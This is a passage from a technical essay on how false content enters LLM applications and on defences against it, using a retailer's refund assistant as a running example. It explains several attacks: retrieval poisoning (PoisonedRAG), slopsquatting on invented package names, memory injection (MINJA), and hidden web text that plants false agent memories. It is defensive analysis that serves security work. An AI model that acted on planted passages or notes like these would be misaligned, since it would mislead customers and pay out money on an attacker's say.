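The retailer might never notice such an attack. Suppose the assistant tells the coat customer that return periods vary and that she should consult several sources. She might learn about the 60-day exchange period only after it has ended. Her complaint would look like the result of poor documentation, and staff might rewrite a page that hadn't caused the problem.

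### False but fully grounded

Software that compares answers with the retrieved passages would approve the 90-day refund period, because the review supports it. As with the outdated exchange page, the answer is false but fully grounded. But here an attacker can choose which answer will be wrong and write the evidence for it.

A stricter check doesn't easily solve the problem. Suppose the search retrieves both the planted review and the real returns page, and the software rejects any claim that a passage contradicts. It will reject the false 90-day answer because of the returns page and the correct 30-day answer because of the review. The assistant can then give neither answer, so the attacker has caused something close to a soft failure. Going with the majority of passages would help only if genuine passages outnumber planted ones.

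Checking whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question, as Joren and colleagues did, does not help either. A planted review that states a definite refund period makes the context look sufficient, even when the genuine documents don't contain the answer and the assistant should have abstained.

Zou and colleagues tested two systems that do more checking than ordinary RAG. Self-RAG uses a model trained to decide when to use retrieved passages and to critique its own output. CRAG adds a small evaluator that judges the quality of the passages, including their relevance to the question. PoisonedRAG still succeeded against them 73% to 87% of the time. The planted texts were relevant to the questions, so a relevance check was unlikely to reject them. The experiments didn't separately test a check that compares each claim with the passages, but they suggest that a system's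 own review of its evidence can miss most planted claims.

The false answer can also outlast the passage that caused it. If the assistant saves a note that refunds are available for 90 days, deleting the review that contained the passage won't remove the note.

### Trusting the context and doubting it

To reduce hallucination, developers want a model to rely on the retrieved passages rather than its memory. The returns page gives 30 days, so the assistant should say 30 even if most shops in its training text allowed 14. To resist poisoning, they want the model to discount a passage that looks wrong. Both situations can involve the same conflict between the model's memory and the retrieved text.

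Two benchmarks from 2024 treat this conflict in opposite ways. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou gave six leading models of the time more than 1,200 questions with passages in which the answer had sometimes been altered. When a model could answer correctly without the passage but the passage gave a wrong answer, the model adopted the wrong answer more than 60% of the time. Models did this less often when the altered answer was further from the truth, and more often when they were less confident in their own answer.

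*FaithEval*, by Ming and colleagues, includes passages that contradict well-known facts, and a model passes if it answers according to the passage. Even leading models often failed to stay faithful to the text they were given, and larger ones weren't consistently better. A model that repeats a false passage therefore does well on this part of *FaithEval* and badly on *ClashEval*. Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination is consistent with *FaithEval* because it doesn't depend on whether the passage is true.

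Training a model to score well on *FaithEval* would probably make it easier to poison. To test this directly, researchers would train copies of one model to different levels of faithfulness and then plant the same passages for each. The poisoning studies described here didn't do this, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Some evidence supports the worry, but it is inconclusive. Chang and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that the trained versions were generally more likely to obey the planted order. But training a model to follow instructions is different from training it to report passages accurately, and the planted text was an order, not a claim. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 are also inconclusive, since the model was better at reporting its inputs but more willing to accept unverifiable claims of authorization.

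PoisonedRAG, however, succeeded less often against Self-RAG (73% to 87% of the time) than against ordinary RAG with PaLM 2 (91% to 99%). Self-RAG's training was meant to make answers more factual and better supported by evidence, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily make a system easier to poison. But the comparison can't show that the training made the system safer, because the underlying models were different.

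Making a model more cautious also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that models with strong prior knowledge may ignore planted text, but warn that choosing a model that refuses more often could make the application less useful. The soft-failure attack is a more serious problem for this approach because it makes the model treat genuine passages as unreliable. If a model hedges whenever sources disagree, attackers have a reason to create disagreement.

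How much a model should doubt passages depends on how well it can distinguish planted ones from genuine ones. Suppose 1,000 passages contradict a model's memory, and 10 of them are planted. If the model can't tell which are planted and rejects 30% of all the passages, it will on average reject 3 planted passages and 297 genuine ones. The model can use its memory to do better on well-known public facts. If a passage contradicts its memory of the capital of France, the passage is probably false, and the model can safely reject it.

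The retailer's assistant has no such advantage. Most of what it learned about refunds in training comes from other shops, and both 30 and 90 days are plausible periods. *ClashEval* suggests that models are especially likely to adopt a false claim in this situation, where the claim is plausible and the model has little confidence in its own answer. Even a careful reader couldn't tell from the wording of the two passages which is right. The shop's staff wrote the returns page and a stranger wrote the review, but the assistant can use that difference only if the application records who wrote each passage and the model takes the record into account.

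## How false output comes back as trusted input

Outsiders planted the false passages described so far, but a model can also produce them. When an application saves something a model made up, a later session may read it with no sign that it was made up. Sometimes the model invents the name of something that doesn't exist, and an outsider can exploit this just by creating something with that name.

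### Names that an outsider can claim

Programmers install much of their code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, which hold packages of code that other people have written. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker publishes malicious code under one of these invented names, the next developer who follows the recommendation installs it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker needs no access to the developer or the model, and anyone with an email address can publish a package.

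Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names against lists from the two languages' registries. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% didn't exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. Most of the nonexistent names weren't misspellings. Among those for Python, only 13% were within two characters of a real name, and almost half were at least six characters away. About 9% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

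Looking up each package name before installing it doesn't stop an attacker who has registered the name, because the lookup finds the attacker's package. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails anyway. The check relies on a list that the attacker can add to, much as a check against retrieved passages relies on a collection that may include a stranger's review.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration by Bar Lanyado, who published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated scanners and copying services also download new packages, so this figure isn't a count of misled developers.

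Invented web addresses carry a similar risk. Suppose the retailer's assistant sends a customer to a returns site at an address that nobody has registered. An outsider could register it and ask visitors for their card details. If the assistant instead invents a page within the retailer's own site, the customer only gets an error message, because an outsider can't publish there. The package studies don't measure how often models invent either kind of address.

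### Why repetition matters more than the error rate

A package name that a model invents only once is almost no use to an attacker. Spracklen and colleagues therefore reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, more than once in 58%, and never in 39%. A name that a model gave half the time would appear in all ten reruns only about once in a thousand (0.5¹⁰), so for many of these prompts the invented package must have been close to the model's standard answer.

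Suppose 1,000 developers ask each of two models the same question. The first model invents a package in 20% of its replies but uses a different name every time, so an attacker who registers one of those 200 names reaches one developer. The second model invents a package only a quarter as often, in 5% of its replies, but always uses the same name, so an attacker who registers that name reaches 50 developers.

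Asking a model whether a package exists can catch some of these invented packages. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested this way were right more than 75% of the time. Further training on valid answers reduced one DeepSeek model's rate of invented packages from 16% to under 3%, but also halved the model's score on a standard coding test.

The reruns probably overstate how often real users would see the same name, because they repeated each prompt word for word. Developers phrase their questions differently, and Ganesh and colleagues showed how much rewording can change a model's answers. Different models also seldom invent the same name. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

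### Invented names in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others.

Smaller models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small, and 11.5% with retrieval. The average would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as missing packages. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a similar rate for local coding models, with 179 of 823 package recommendations flagged as hallucinated.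 About half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, where a classifier judged their descriptions suspicious. The name it flagged most often was "pil", an easy mistake for the image library Pillow, so the flagged packages were not necessarily planted by attackers.

Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented, so registering one of them could reach users of several companies' products. (Earlier versions of his paper gave 127, partly because he had counted some correct code as errors.) *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports that newer models tend to make one-off mistakes. Both findings can be true, since a few shared names may exist among many that never recur. Churilov took only one sample per prompt, so his study can't show whether individual models still repeat invented names as much as they did in 2024.

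Attackers don't seem to be registering these names in large numbers. Churilov's list of invented names was accidentally public for six months, so he could compare published names with unpublished ones. About 1% of each group gained a registered package in that time, and his data rule out publication having raised the rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. But at least 23 of the packages the models suggested had once contained malware, which the registries had removed, and someone registered malware under another suggested name after his tests. The attackers may have chosen some of those names for other reasons, such as their similarity to real packages. Slopsquatting is possible and inexpensive, but the hallucination rate is a poor guide to how often it happens.

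### Instructions that people copied

An invented name can also spread without the model inventing it again. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido documents a package called react-codeshift that had never existed. Its name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to October 2025, when someone added 47 model-written "skills" to a public code repository, apparently without review. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. At least two of these skills included instructions to run the nonexistent package.

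By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. Most were direct copies of the original. One user had put the file into more than 30 of his own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Eriksen's package, which was empty and caused no harm, received about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package, and then one to four a day for the next five days. He concluded that agents were following the instructions. That is plausible, because downloads of such packages usually stop after the first day, but the figures don't identify who was downloading.

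Any agent that loaded the file received the hallucination as an instruction from what looked like a legitimate source. The agent couldn't tell from the file that a model had invented the package. Its user might not have noticed either, since skill files look like documentation. In October, before anyone had registered the name, looking it up would have shown that the package didn't exist. People also make this mistake without a model. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes a software project whose documentation told users to run a package that nobody had published.

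### How a guess becomes a fact about the customer

People did most of the copying in Eriksen's case, but an application with memory can save and reuse a model's mistakes automatically. A model doesn't normally remember earlier chats, so the application saves notes and puts some of them into later contexts. A note should keep its provenance, the record of where it came from and who vouched for it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes what a user said from what a system concluded about her, and recommends making each traceable to its basis. If a note contains only the conclusion, a later model can't tell whether the user said it or a system inferred it.

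In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) found that all 12 models they tested made unsupported claims about people, at rates from 35% to 49%. They gave each model three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for things such as a birthday gift, a dating profile and a description of the person's home. Another model judged the resulting 143,616 claims. It accepted claims that restated a fact or went one common-sense step beyond it, and counted the rest as unsupported. A human checker reviewed 400 of the claims and agreed with the model's judgement on 95% of them.

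Some of the tasks almost required the models to make things up, because a model can't tell what furniture someone owns from three facts about her job and hobbies. Claims about the home were unsupported 58% of the time. The rate was 27% for the birthday gift task, which is closer to what a shop's assistant might do. When the researchers asked the models directly what they could infer, fewer than 5% of the inferences were wrong. So the models could often avoid unsupported claims, but made many of them when the task called for detail.

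Sun and colleagues also tested memory by having each model update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. Several models almost never removed an attribute. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. But the test had only two invented users, and the prompt told the models to retain earlier attributes. GPT-5.4 nano's profiles hardly grew under the same prompt.

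Asking a model to check its notes before saving them is only a partial remedy. Within most models, the self-check was fairly good at identifying the responses with more unsupported claims, but it could mislead a developer choosing between models. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate of unsupported claims, 13%, when it actually had the highest, 49% according to the judge.

The memory software can add its own mistake by removing the doubt from a remark. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a model to turn conversations into short facts. In ten tests on each, the products turned a casual remark that a user called Alice had become an administrator into a definite statement that she was one. A system that stored the remark word for word never did this.

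This can happen without an attacker. Kwon wrote conversations that mentioned Alice's administrator role, which she later lost. When the correction was in the same conversation, both products updated the note, and an agent that controlled access made no mistakes. When the correction happened elsewhere, the note kept the old fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. The tests were small and artificial, but a shop's records could easily go out of date in the same way.

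### Notes that an attacker plants

An attacker can also get an agent to write a false note in its own memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit the memory or see anyone else's messages. He sends a series of requests that lead the agent to a false conclusion, for example that one patient's records are now stored under another patient's number. The agent saves this reasoning as an example for later tasks. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example, follows it and looks up the wrong person.

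The researchers tested a health-records agent, a shopping agent and a general question-answering agent, all built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agents recorded the false reasoning in 98.2% of attempts and reproduced it for 76.8% of later questions about the target. The reproduction rate ranged from 57% on one set of health records to 99% for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

MINJA depends on every user sharing one memory. The retailer could prevent the simple form of the attack by keeping each customer's notes separate, although someone who broke into a customer's account could still plant notes there. Detecting the malicious requests was harder. When told to flag anything risky, GPT-4o caught 123 of 135 malicious requests on one set of health records but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. In the shopping test, it flagged no harmless requests but caught only 53 of 135 malicious ones.

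Genuine records can make the attack less effective. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions, and tried the attack on health-records agents with and without earlier memories. Six genuine memories, two of them about the targeted patient, made a large difference:

| Model | Attack success with empty memory | With six genuine memories |
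|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% |

Dong and colleagues had seen a similar effect on one set of health records, where the success rate fell from 69% to 31% as the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100. But it stayed at 89% on the other set and at 98% for the shopping agent. Genuine records seem to help when they resemble the victim's question closely enough to be retrieved instead of the false ones.

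The contrast between the two papers is less clear than it looks in the table. Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, and their attacker sent two malicious requests before the victim's question. Dong and colleagues used 15 attack questions for each pair of patients and sent several versions of each. Raising the number of attacker requests from two to four made little difference in the later study, but a more persistent attacker might still do better. The comparison does show that a success rate measured with an almost empty memory shouldn't be applied to a shop with years of notes.

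Planted notes may also come from web pages. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a page about travel disruption. Text hidden from human visitors names a fake company as the official emergency booking service. The assistant saves this as a fact and recommends the company a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that Forcepoint's main concern is that the note outlasts the session in which the assistant read the page.

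There is less evidence about how well this works. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), no earlier study had tested it against state-of-the-art agents. One published attack required the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, so memory software that removes duplicates would stop it.

### One false note and five later chats

Suppose the customer's coat arrived late, eight days after she bought it. She asked whether the delay would give her longer to get a refund, and the assistant said it might. The memory software then saved a note that she had a 60-day refund period. Nobody at the shop had agreed to this, and the 60-day figure came from the exchange page.

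The application loads a customer's notes at the start of every chat. She contacts the shop five more times, and two of those chats each produce another note containing the false entitlement. The last column shows the result if each note includes its source and an expiry date 30 days after the original guess, and copies keep both.

| Days after purchase | Notes without a source or expiry date | Notes with both |
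|---|---|---|
| 12 | The assistant reads the note but doesn't need it. | The assistant reads a note marked as its own unconfirmed guess. |
| 20 | It tells her that she has 60 days, and saves a note that it confirmed this. | It may still repeat the guess, but the copy keeps the original source and expiry date. |
| 33 | It reads two notes that agree. | It reads two notes that trace back to one guess. |
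| 41 | It refunds £120 for the coat and saves a note that the refund was within her 60 days. | Both notes have expired, so it applies the 30-day rule and offers an exchange. |
| 50 | It reads three notes and refunds a scarf from the same order. | It finds no note and applies the 30-day rule again. |

Without recorded sources, the three notes look like a rule, a confirmation and a precedent, although all come from one guess. Staff who deleted the first note would leave the other two in place. If each note recorded its source, staff could find the other two, and the software could count all three as one piece of evidence.

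The copies must also keep the original's expiry date. If the note saved on day 20 got a fresh 30 days, it would still exist on day 41, and the customer would get her refund. An expiry date doesn't stop a request that arrives before it, such as one on day 35. It also removes true notes, so if a member of staff had really agreed to the longer period, the note should name that person and last for the full 60 days.

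A note about one customer can spread only through her own chats with the shop, but a false note about the shop's rules could reach every customer. If each note, including each copy, is read in five new chats and two of them copy it, the number of new notes doubles each round, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. If an expiry date meant that only two chats read each note, with the same 40% chance of copying, each note would produce 0.8 copies on average and the false rule would tend to die out.

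Researchers have measured several steps in this loop, but separately. Sun and colleagues measured models inventing facts about users, and Kwon measured software turning a remark into a fact that an agent then acted on. MINJA showed that one user's false record can affect another user's session. The evidence is weakest for the copies saved on days 20 and 41. The models in Sun and colleagues' memory test had been told to keep earlier inferences, and people did most of the copying that Eriksen traced. No study described here followed an error that nobody had planted through repeated rewriting in a working product, so the idea that such a loop sustains itself is an inference. The rates of reading and copying in the example are invented.

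### When the label isn't enough

A model may largely ignore a record of who made a claim. Kwon gave five models the same false statement about Alice's access in several wordings. When the wording was definite, they granted 81% of requests. Adding "a user states" made little or no difference for four models, though it reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's rate to 47%. Saying that Alice was "probably" an administrator reduced the rate to between 0% and 40%. The models responded more to how certain the statement sounded than to who had made it. Memory software should therefore keep any doubt expressed in the original statement as well as the speaker's name, although this does not protect against an attacker who states a lie confidently.

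Marking a note as unverified wasn't reliable either. In the tests with mem0, it reduced wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction not to trust the note stopped the mistakes, but the models then passed every request to a person, even when the note was correct.

Kwon got much better results by giving the agent a second source, a directory of everyone's current access. The three models tested this way made every decision correctly. The directory was always right, so the result doesn't cover a second source that is out of date or poisoned. The retailer's assistant could similarly check a note against the existing returns page and order records before relying on it. Forcepoint proposes a related check, in which software holds back a new note that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it.

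A cryptographic signature can prove that a note's source label is genuine, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that it proves only which authorised component wrote the note. If the retailer's own assistant saves a wrong guess, the signature will still be valid. Expiry dates do not stop every attack either. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a record immediately before the victim's request, so the record is still fresh when the request arrives.

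False output can also return through training, where the application's labels and expiry dates have no effect. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examines reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching the right final answer. On two knowledge tasks, GPT-4.1 mini judged that 25% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact. After training, the models were much better at recalling the false facts they had produced, but improved almost not at all on a comparison set of false facts. They remembered claims they had later withdrawn in the same reasoning as strongly as those they had kept.

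## Tying answers to evidence

Kwon's agents stopped making access mistakes once they could compare a note with a second source. An application can similarly compare every answer with evidence before the customer sees it. If the assistant invents a 45-day refund period, no passage supports the claim, so the comparison has a good chance of catching it. Planted claims are harder to catch because the planted text itself supports them. A planted instruction may lead the assistant to issue a refund without making any false statement that could be checked.

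### Choosing the sources

The application can restrict what it searches before the model reads anything. For a refund question, the retailer could search only pages its own staff wrote. This would exclude the customer's review and the saved note from the original five passages, along with any false claim or instruction a stranger had planted in a review. The restriction wouldn't correct the outdated exchange page or stop the assistant from inventing a rule. But reviews are the best evidence about how a coat fits, so the retailer would have to allow them for some questions and not others.

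The restriction should depend on something a stranger can't change. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) doesn't rely on a passage's search rank or timestamp, because attackers can manipulate both. A record of which staff account published a page is harder to fake.

### Testing whether the passages are enough

After the search, the application can check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient if there is at least one plausible answer to the question given the information in it. A plausible answer has to be the right kind of answer, such as a number of days for a question about a refund period, but it doesn't have to be true.

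People labeled 115 difficult combinations of question and context to test whether a model could apply the definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the labels 93% of the time, making about eight mistakes. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model, agreed 88% of the time.

The simplest policy is to abstain whenever the context is insufficient. But the models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes from memory and sometimes by guessing between two options. To keep some of those answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence:

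P(wrong answer) = σ(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, the function σ converts the total into a probability, and the constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the formula to past answers. The application abstains when the probability is above a chosen limit. On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers by more than 5% when the model answered about 70% of the questions. The label did not improve accuracy for Gemma on Musique, a harder set of questions.

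The retailer would probably do better with the simple policy, since the model's memory of refund rules comes mostly from other shops.

A simpler option is to tell the model to abstain if the passages don't contain the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests this by giving three small models the same questions with different passages. An explicit instruction helped when the evidence was missing. When the passages supported a wrong answer, abstention fell sharply in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and prompting policy. Asking the models to reason step by step added little.

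A sufficiency test may catch a planted claim if the search also retrieves a genuine passage. The definition treats contradictory information as insufficient, so a returns page that gives 30 days and a review that gives 90 should make the assistant abstain. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction and abstained in every task with conflicting sources, while many other models relied on one source. But it also had the highest rate of abstaining when the evidence was sufficient, at 25.9%.

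The test doesn't detect planted instructions. For example, the returns page answers the refund question whether or not a review also contains an instruction for the assistant to pay everyone.

Labelling a context as either sufficient or insufficient can also hide a partial answer. *CLADE* (2026) criticises Joren and colleagues for grouping passages that narrow down an answer with passages that don't help at all. If a customer asks about exchanging a clearance coat, the exchange page supports stating the general 60-day rule but not applying it to clearance goods. A useful reply would give the rule and say that staff need to confirm whether it applies. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) therefore evaluates answers to such questions part by part.

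Developers can also train a model to abstain, but the results have been mixed. When Joren and colleagues trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, the models often gave more correct answers but still hallucinated more often than they abstained. The choice of training examples may matter a great deal. *GRACE* (2026) warns that if the answerable examples contain only useful passages, a model can learn to look for irrelevant text instead of judging whether the evidence is enough.

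### Citing a passage for each claim

The application can require the model to cite a passage after every claim as it writes. It can then automatically reject any claim that has no citation or cites a passage the search never returned. This catches some fabrications, but as the tests of legal research tools showed, a model can cite a real passage that doesn't support its claim.

A citation also doesn't reliably identify the passage that influenced the answer. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to cite the texts behind answers that an attacker had caused. The attacker's planted texts made up 61% to 74% of the cited texts when they contained false claims, but only 21% to 25% when they contained instructions. A larger model might do better, but an attacker can also inject instructions about what to cite.

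Citations still help against a planted claim if the customer or a staff member looks at them. A refund rule sourced to a customer review is suspicious even when the review supports it. A citation won't stop a planted instruction that makes the assistant pay, because the assistant can pay without citing anything.

### Checking each claim afterwards

After the model has written its answer, another model can check it. The checker splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, then scores how well each passage supports each claim, usually from 0 to 1. A simple version gives each claim the score of its best passage:

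support(claim) = highest value of support(passage, claim)

The application keeps claims that reach a threshold and drops or flags the rest.

Suppose the assistant tells the coat customer that refunds end after 30 days, that she can still exchange the coat for another size, and that sending it back is free. According to the exchange page, the shop delivers the new size for free, but the page has no information about the cost of returning the old one. The scores below are invented.

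| Claim | What the passages support | Score | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds end 30 days after purchase | The returns page gives this rule | 0.97 | Kept | Kept |
| A coat bought 41 days ago can be exchanged for another size | The exchange page allows 60 days | 0.66 | Kept | Flagged (false alarm) |
| Sending the old coat back is free | Only delivery of the new size is free | 0.74 | Kept (missed error) | Flagged |

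The lower threshold misses the error and raises no false alarms. The higher one catches the error but also flags a correct claim. No threshold would get all three right, because the unsupported claim has a higher score than one of the supported claims. This can easily happen when a false claim closely matches the wording of a passage and a true one requires some arithmetic.

How the software handles a flagged claim matters as much as the threshold. If it deletes both flagged claims, the rest of the reply is grounded, but it tells the customer only that she can't have a refund and leaves out the option she needs. Sending the flagged claims to staff would avoid this. The retailer could also set a strict threshold for promises that cost money and a looser one for other statements.

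A single score for the whole answer hides these differences. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* explains that RAGAS, a widely used set of measures for RAG systems, defines faithfulness as the share of an answer's statements that the context supports. This answer scores two-thirds, and it would score the same if the invented claim were about the refund period instead of the postage.

Checking claims against passages is the most direct defence against unsupported claims, but the checker will approve a planted claim that a passage supports. It may also approve a false statement the assistant made because of a planted instruction, if it treats that instruction as evidence. And if the assistant pays the refund without stating anything, there is nothing to check. The application could require the assistant to justify each payment beforehand, and check the justification. A claim that a coat bought 41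 days ago qualifies for a refund should then fail when checked against the returns page, unless someone has also planted a false rule.

### How accurate the checkers are

Models' answers still need checking even when the models have the right document. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports figures from Vectara's leaderboard, which measures unsupported content in summaries. On 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

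The main public test of the checkers themselves is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. The version that *ThinknCheck* (2026) uses has about 29,300 test items. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading here. If 90% of claims are supported, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

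In *HalluGuard* (2025), the open model Qwen3-32B had an average balanced accuracy of 77.6% across the 11 datasets. It reached 85.9% on RAGTruth, which contains output from RAG systems, but only 60.2% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions. Scores in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also varied widely between datasets, from 76.7 to 94.4 for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 48.5 to 86.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. These models are old by now, but the variation suggests that developers should test a checker on their application's own documents instead of relying on an average. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites an evaluation of 21 model judges whose rankings also changed between benchmarks.

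A checker that scores 86% still makes many errors. Suppose it accepts 86% of supported claims and rejects 86% of unsupported ones, and that 100 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported. It will catch 86 of those 100 but also flag 126 of the 900 supported claims, so most of its flags will be false alarms. If its errors are independent, about 36% of fully supported three-claim answers will have at least one flag (1 − 0.86³). A developer therefore needs to know both the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. *GauntletScore* reports these separately, beside its headline score.

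The alternative is to have a person check the answers. *GauntletScore* reports that the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed in September 2026 that a human verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. That is reasonable for a court filing, but a shop can't have someone check every chat.

### Checks that need no source

Some checks compare a model's answers with each other instead of with a document. The best-known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The application asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In a simple version that counts answers,

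semantic entropy = −Σ share × ln(share)

The sum runs over the groups, and each share is the fraction of answers in that group.

Suppose the retailer's assistant gives ten answers to a question about exchanging clearance goods. Five allow 60 days, three refuse the exchange and two allow 14 days. The entropy is 1.03, which suggests the assistant is guessing. If all ten allow 60 days in different words, they form one group and the entropy is zero.

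Zero entropy shows only that the model is consistent. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it every time, as Ganesh and colleagues found with many of the errors on TruthfulQA. Spracklen and colleagues found that some invented package names came back in all ten reruns. A check for disagreement would also pass these names, which are the most useful to an attacker.

Semantic entropy therefore catches unsupported claims only when they vary across the model's answers. It usually misses a planted claim or instruction that works reliably, because every answer comes from the same poisoned context. An attack that works half the time could split the answers into two equal groups, giving an entropy of 0.69, so the check may detect unreliable attacks more easily than reliable ones.

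### Answering from each passage separately

If the model reads all the passages together, one planted passage can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG, built by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer that came from it.

For multiple-choice questions, the system works as follows:

1. It retrieves *k* passages.
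2. The model answers the question once for each passage, seeing no others, and replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
3. The system counts the answers and returns the one with the most votes.

The guarantee comes from counting the votes of the genuine passages. If an attacker can plant at most *k′* passages, at least *k* − *k′* genuine ones remain. The attack cannot change the result if, among those,

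votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

because the planted passages can add at most *k′* votes to the runner-up. This holds whatever the attacker writes, even if she knows exactly how the defence works.

Suppose the retailer's search returns ten passages about refunds, one of them a planted review. Of the nine genuine passages, six lead to the answer "30 days" and three to "I don't know", which isn't counted as a vote. The planted review adds only one vote for "90 days", which can't overcome a lead of 6, so the answer is safe.

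Now suppose the attacker has planted six of the ten passages. Even if all four genuine passages lead to "30 days", the attacker wins 6 to 4. The lead among the genuine passages is 4, which is less than the six planted, so the guarantee does not apply.

Free-form answers are harder to count because "30 days" and "you have thirty days from purchase" don't match. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that reach a minimum:

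minimum count = min(0.2 × number of answers other than "I don't know", 3)

The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing any passages. With one planted passage, seven of the ten answers are something other than "I don't know", so the minimum count is 1.4 and a keyword must appear in at least two answers. "90 days" appears in only one, so it is dropped. With six planted passages, the minimum is 2 and both "30 days" and "90 days" survive, so the model has to choose between them. Another version combines the passages as the model writes, by adding up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token when given each passage separately.

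Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten web passages per question, one of them malicious. They could guarantee a correct answer for 69% to 71% of the multiple-choice questions, but only 26% to 38% of the short-answer ones. These are worst-case figures, and the system did much better against actual attacks. With Llama 2 on one set of short-answer questions, planted instructions succeeded 97% of the time against ordinary RAG and 12% against RobustRAG's keyword version. For planted claims, the rate fell from 76% to 11%. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, RobustRAG could not guarantee any correct answers.

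RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. The increase stayed below tenfold because each call reads only one passage. Without an attack, accuracy stayed about the same in most of the question-answering tests but fell by 7 percentage points in one. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but weakened the guarantee, since one planted passage could then corrupt a whole group.

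A small shop may not even have six passages that state the same rule. If only the clearance page covers clearance goods, one planted review is enough to tie the vote. Voting therefore helps least on the questions that are easiest to poison. Answering from each passage separately also works badly when the answer depends on facts from two passages. Later work still relies on planted passages being a minority. For example, the default test of *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method with a provable guarantee, has one planted passage among eight.

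Voting helps against planted claims and planted instructions if enough genuine passages answer the question. But an assistant that can pay refunds must not do so while answering from a single passage, because the refund would go out before the vote. Voting also removes a claim that the model invents in only one answer, but not one that it repeats for several passages, such as a return period it learned from other shops.

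### Finding the passage behind a bad answer

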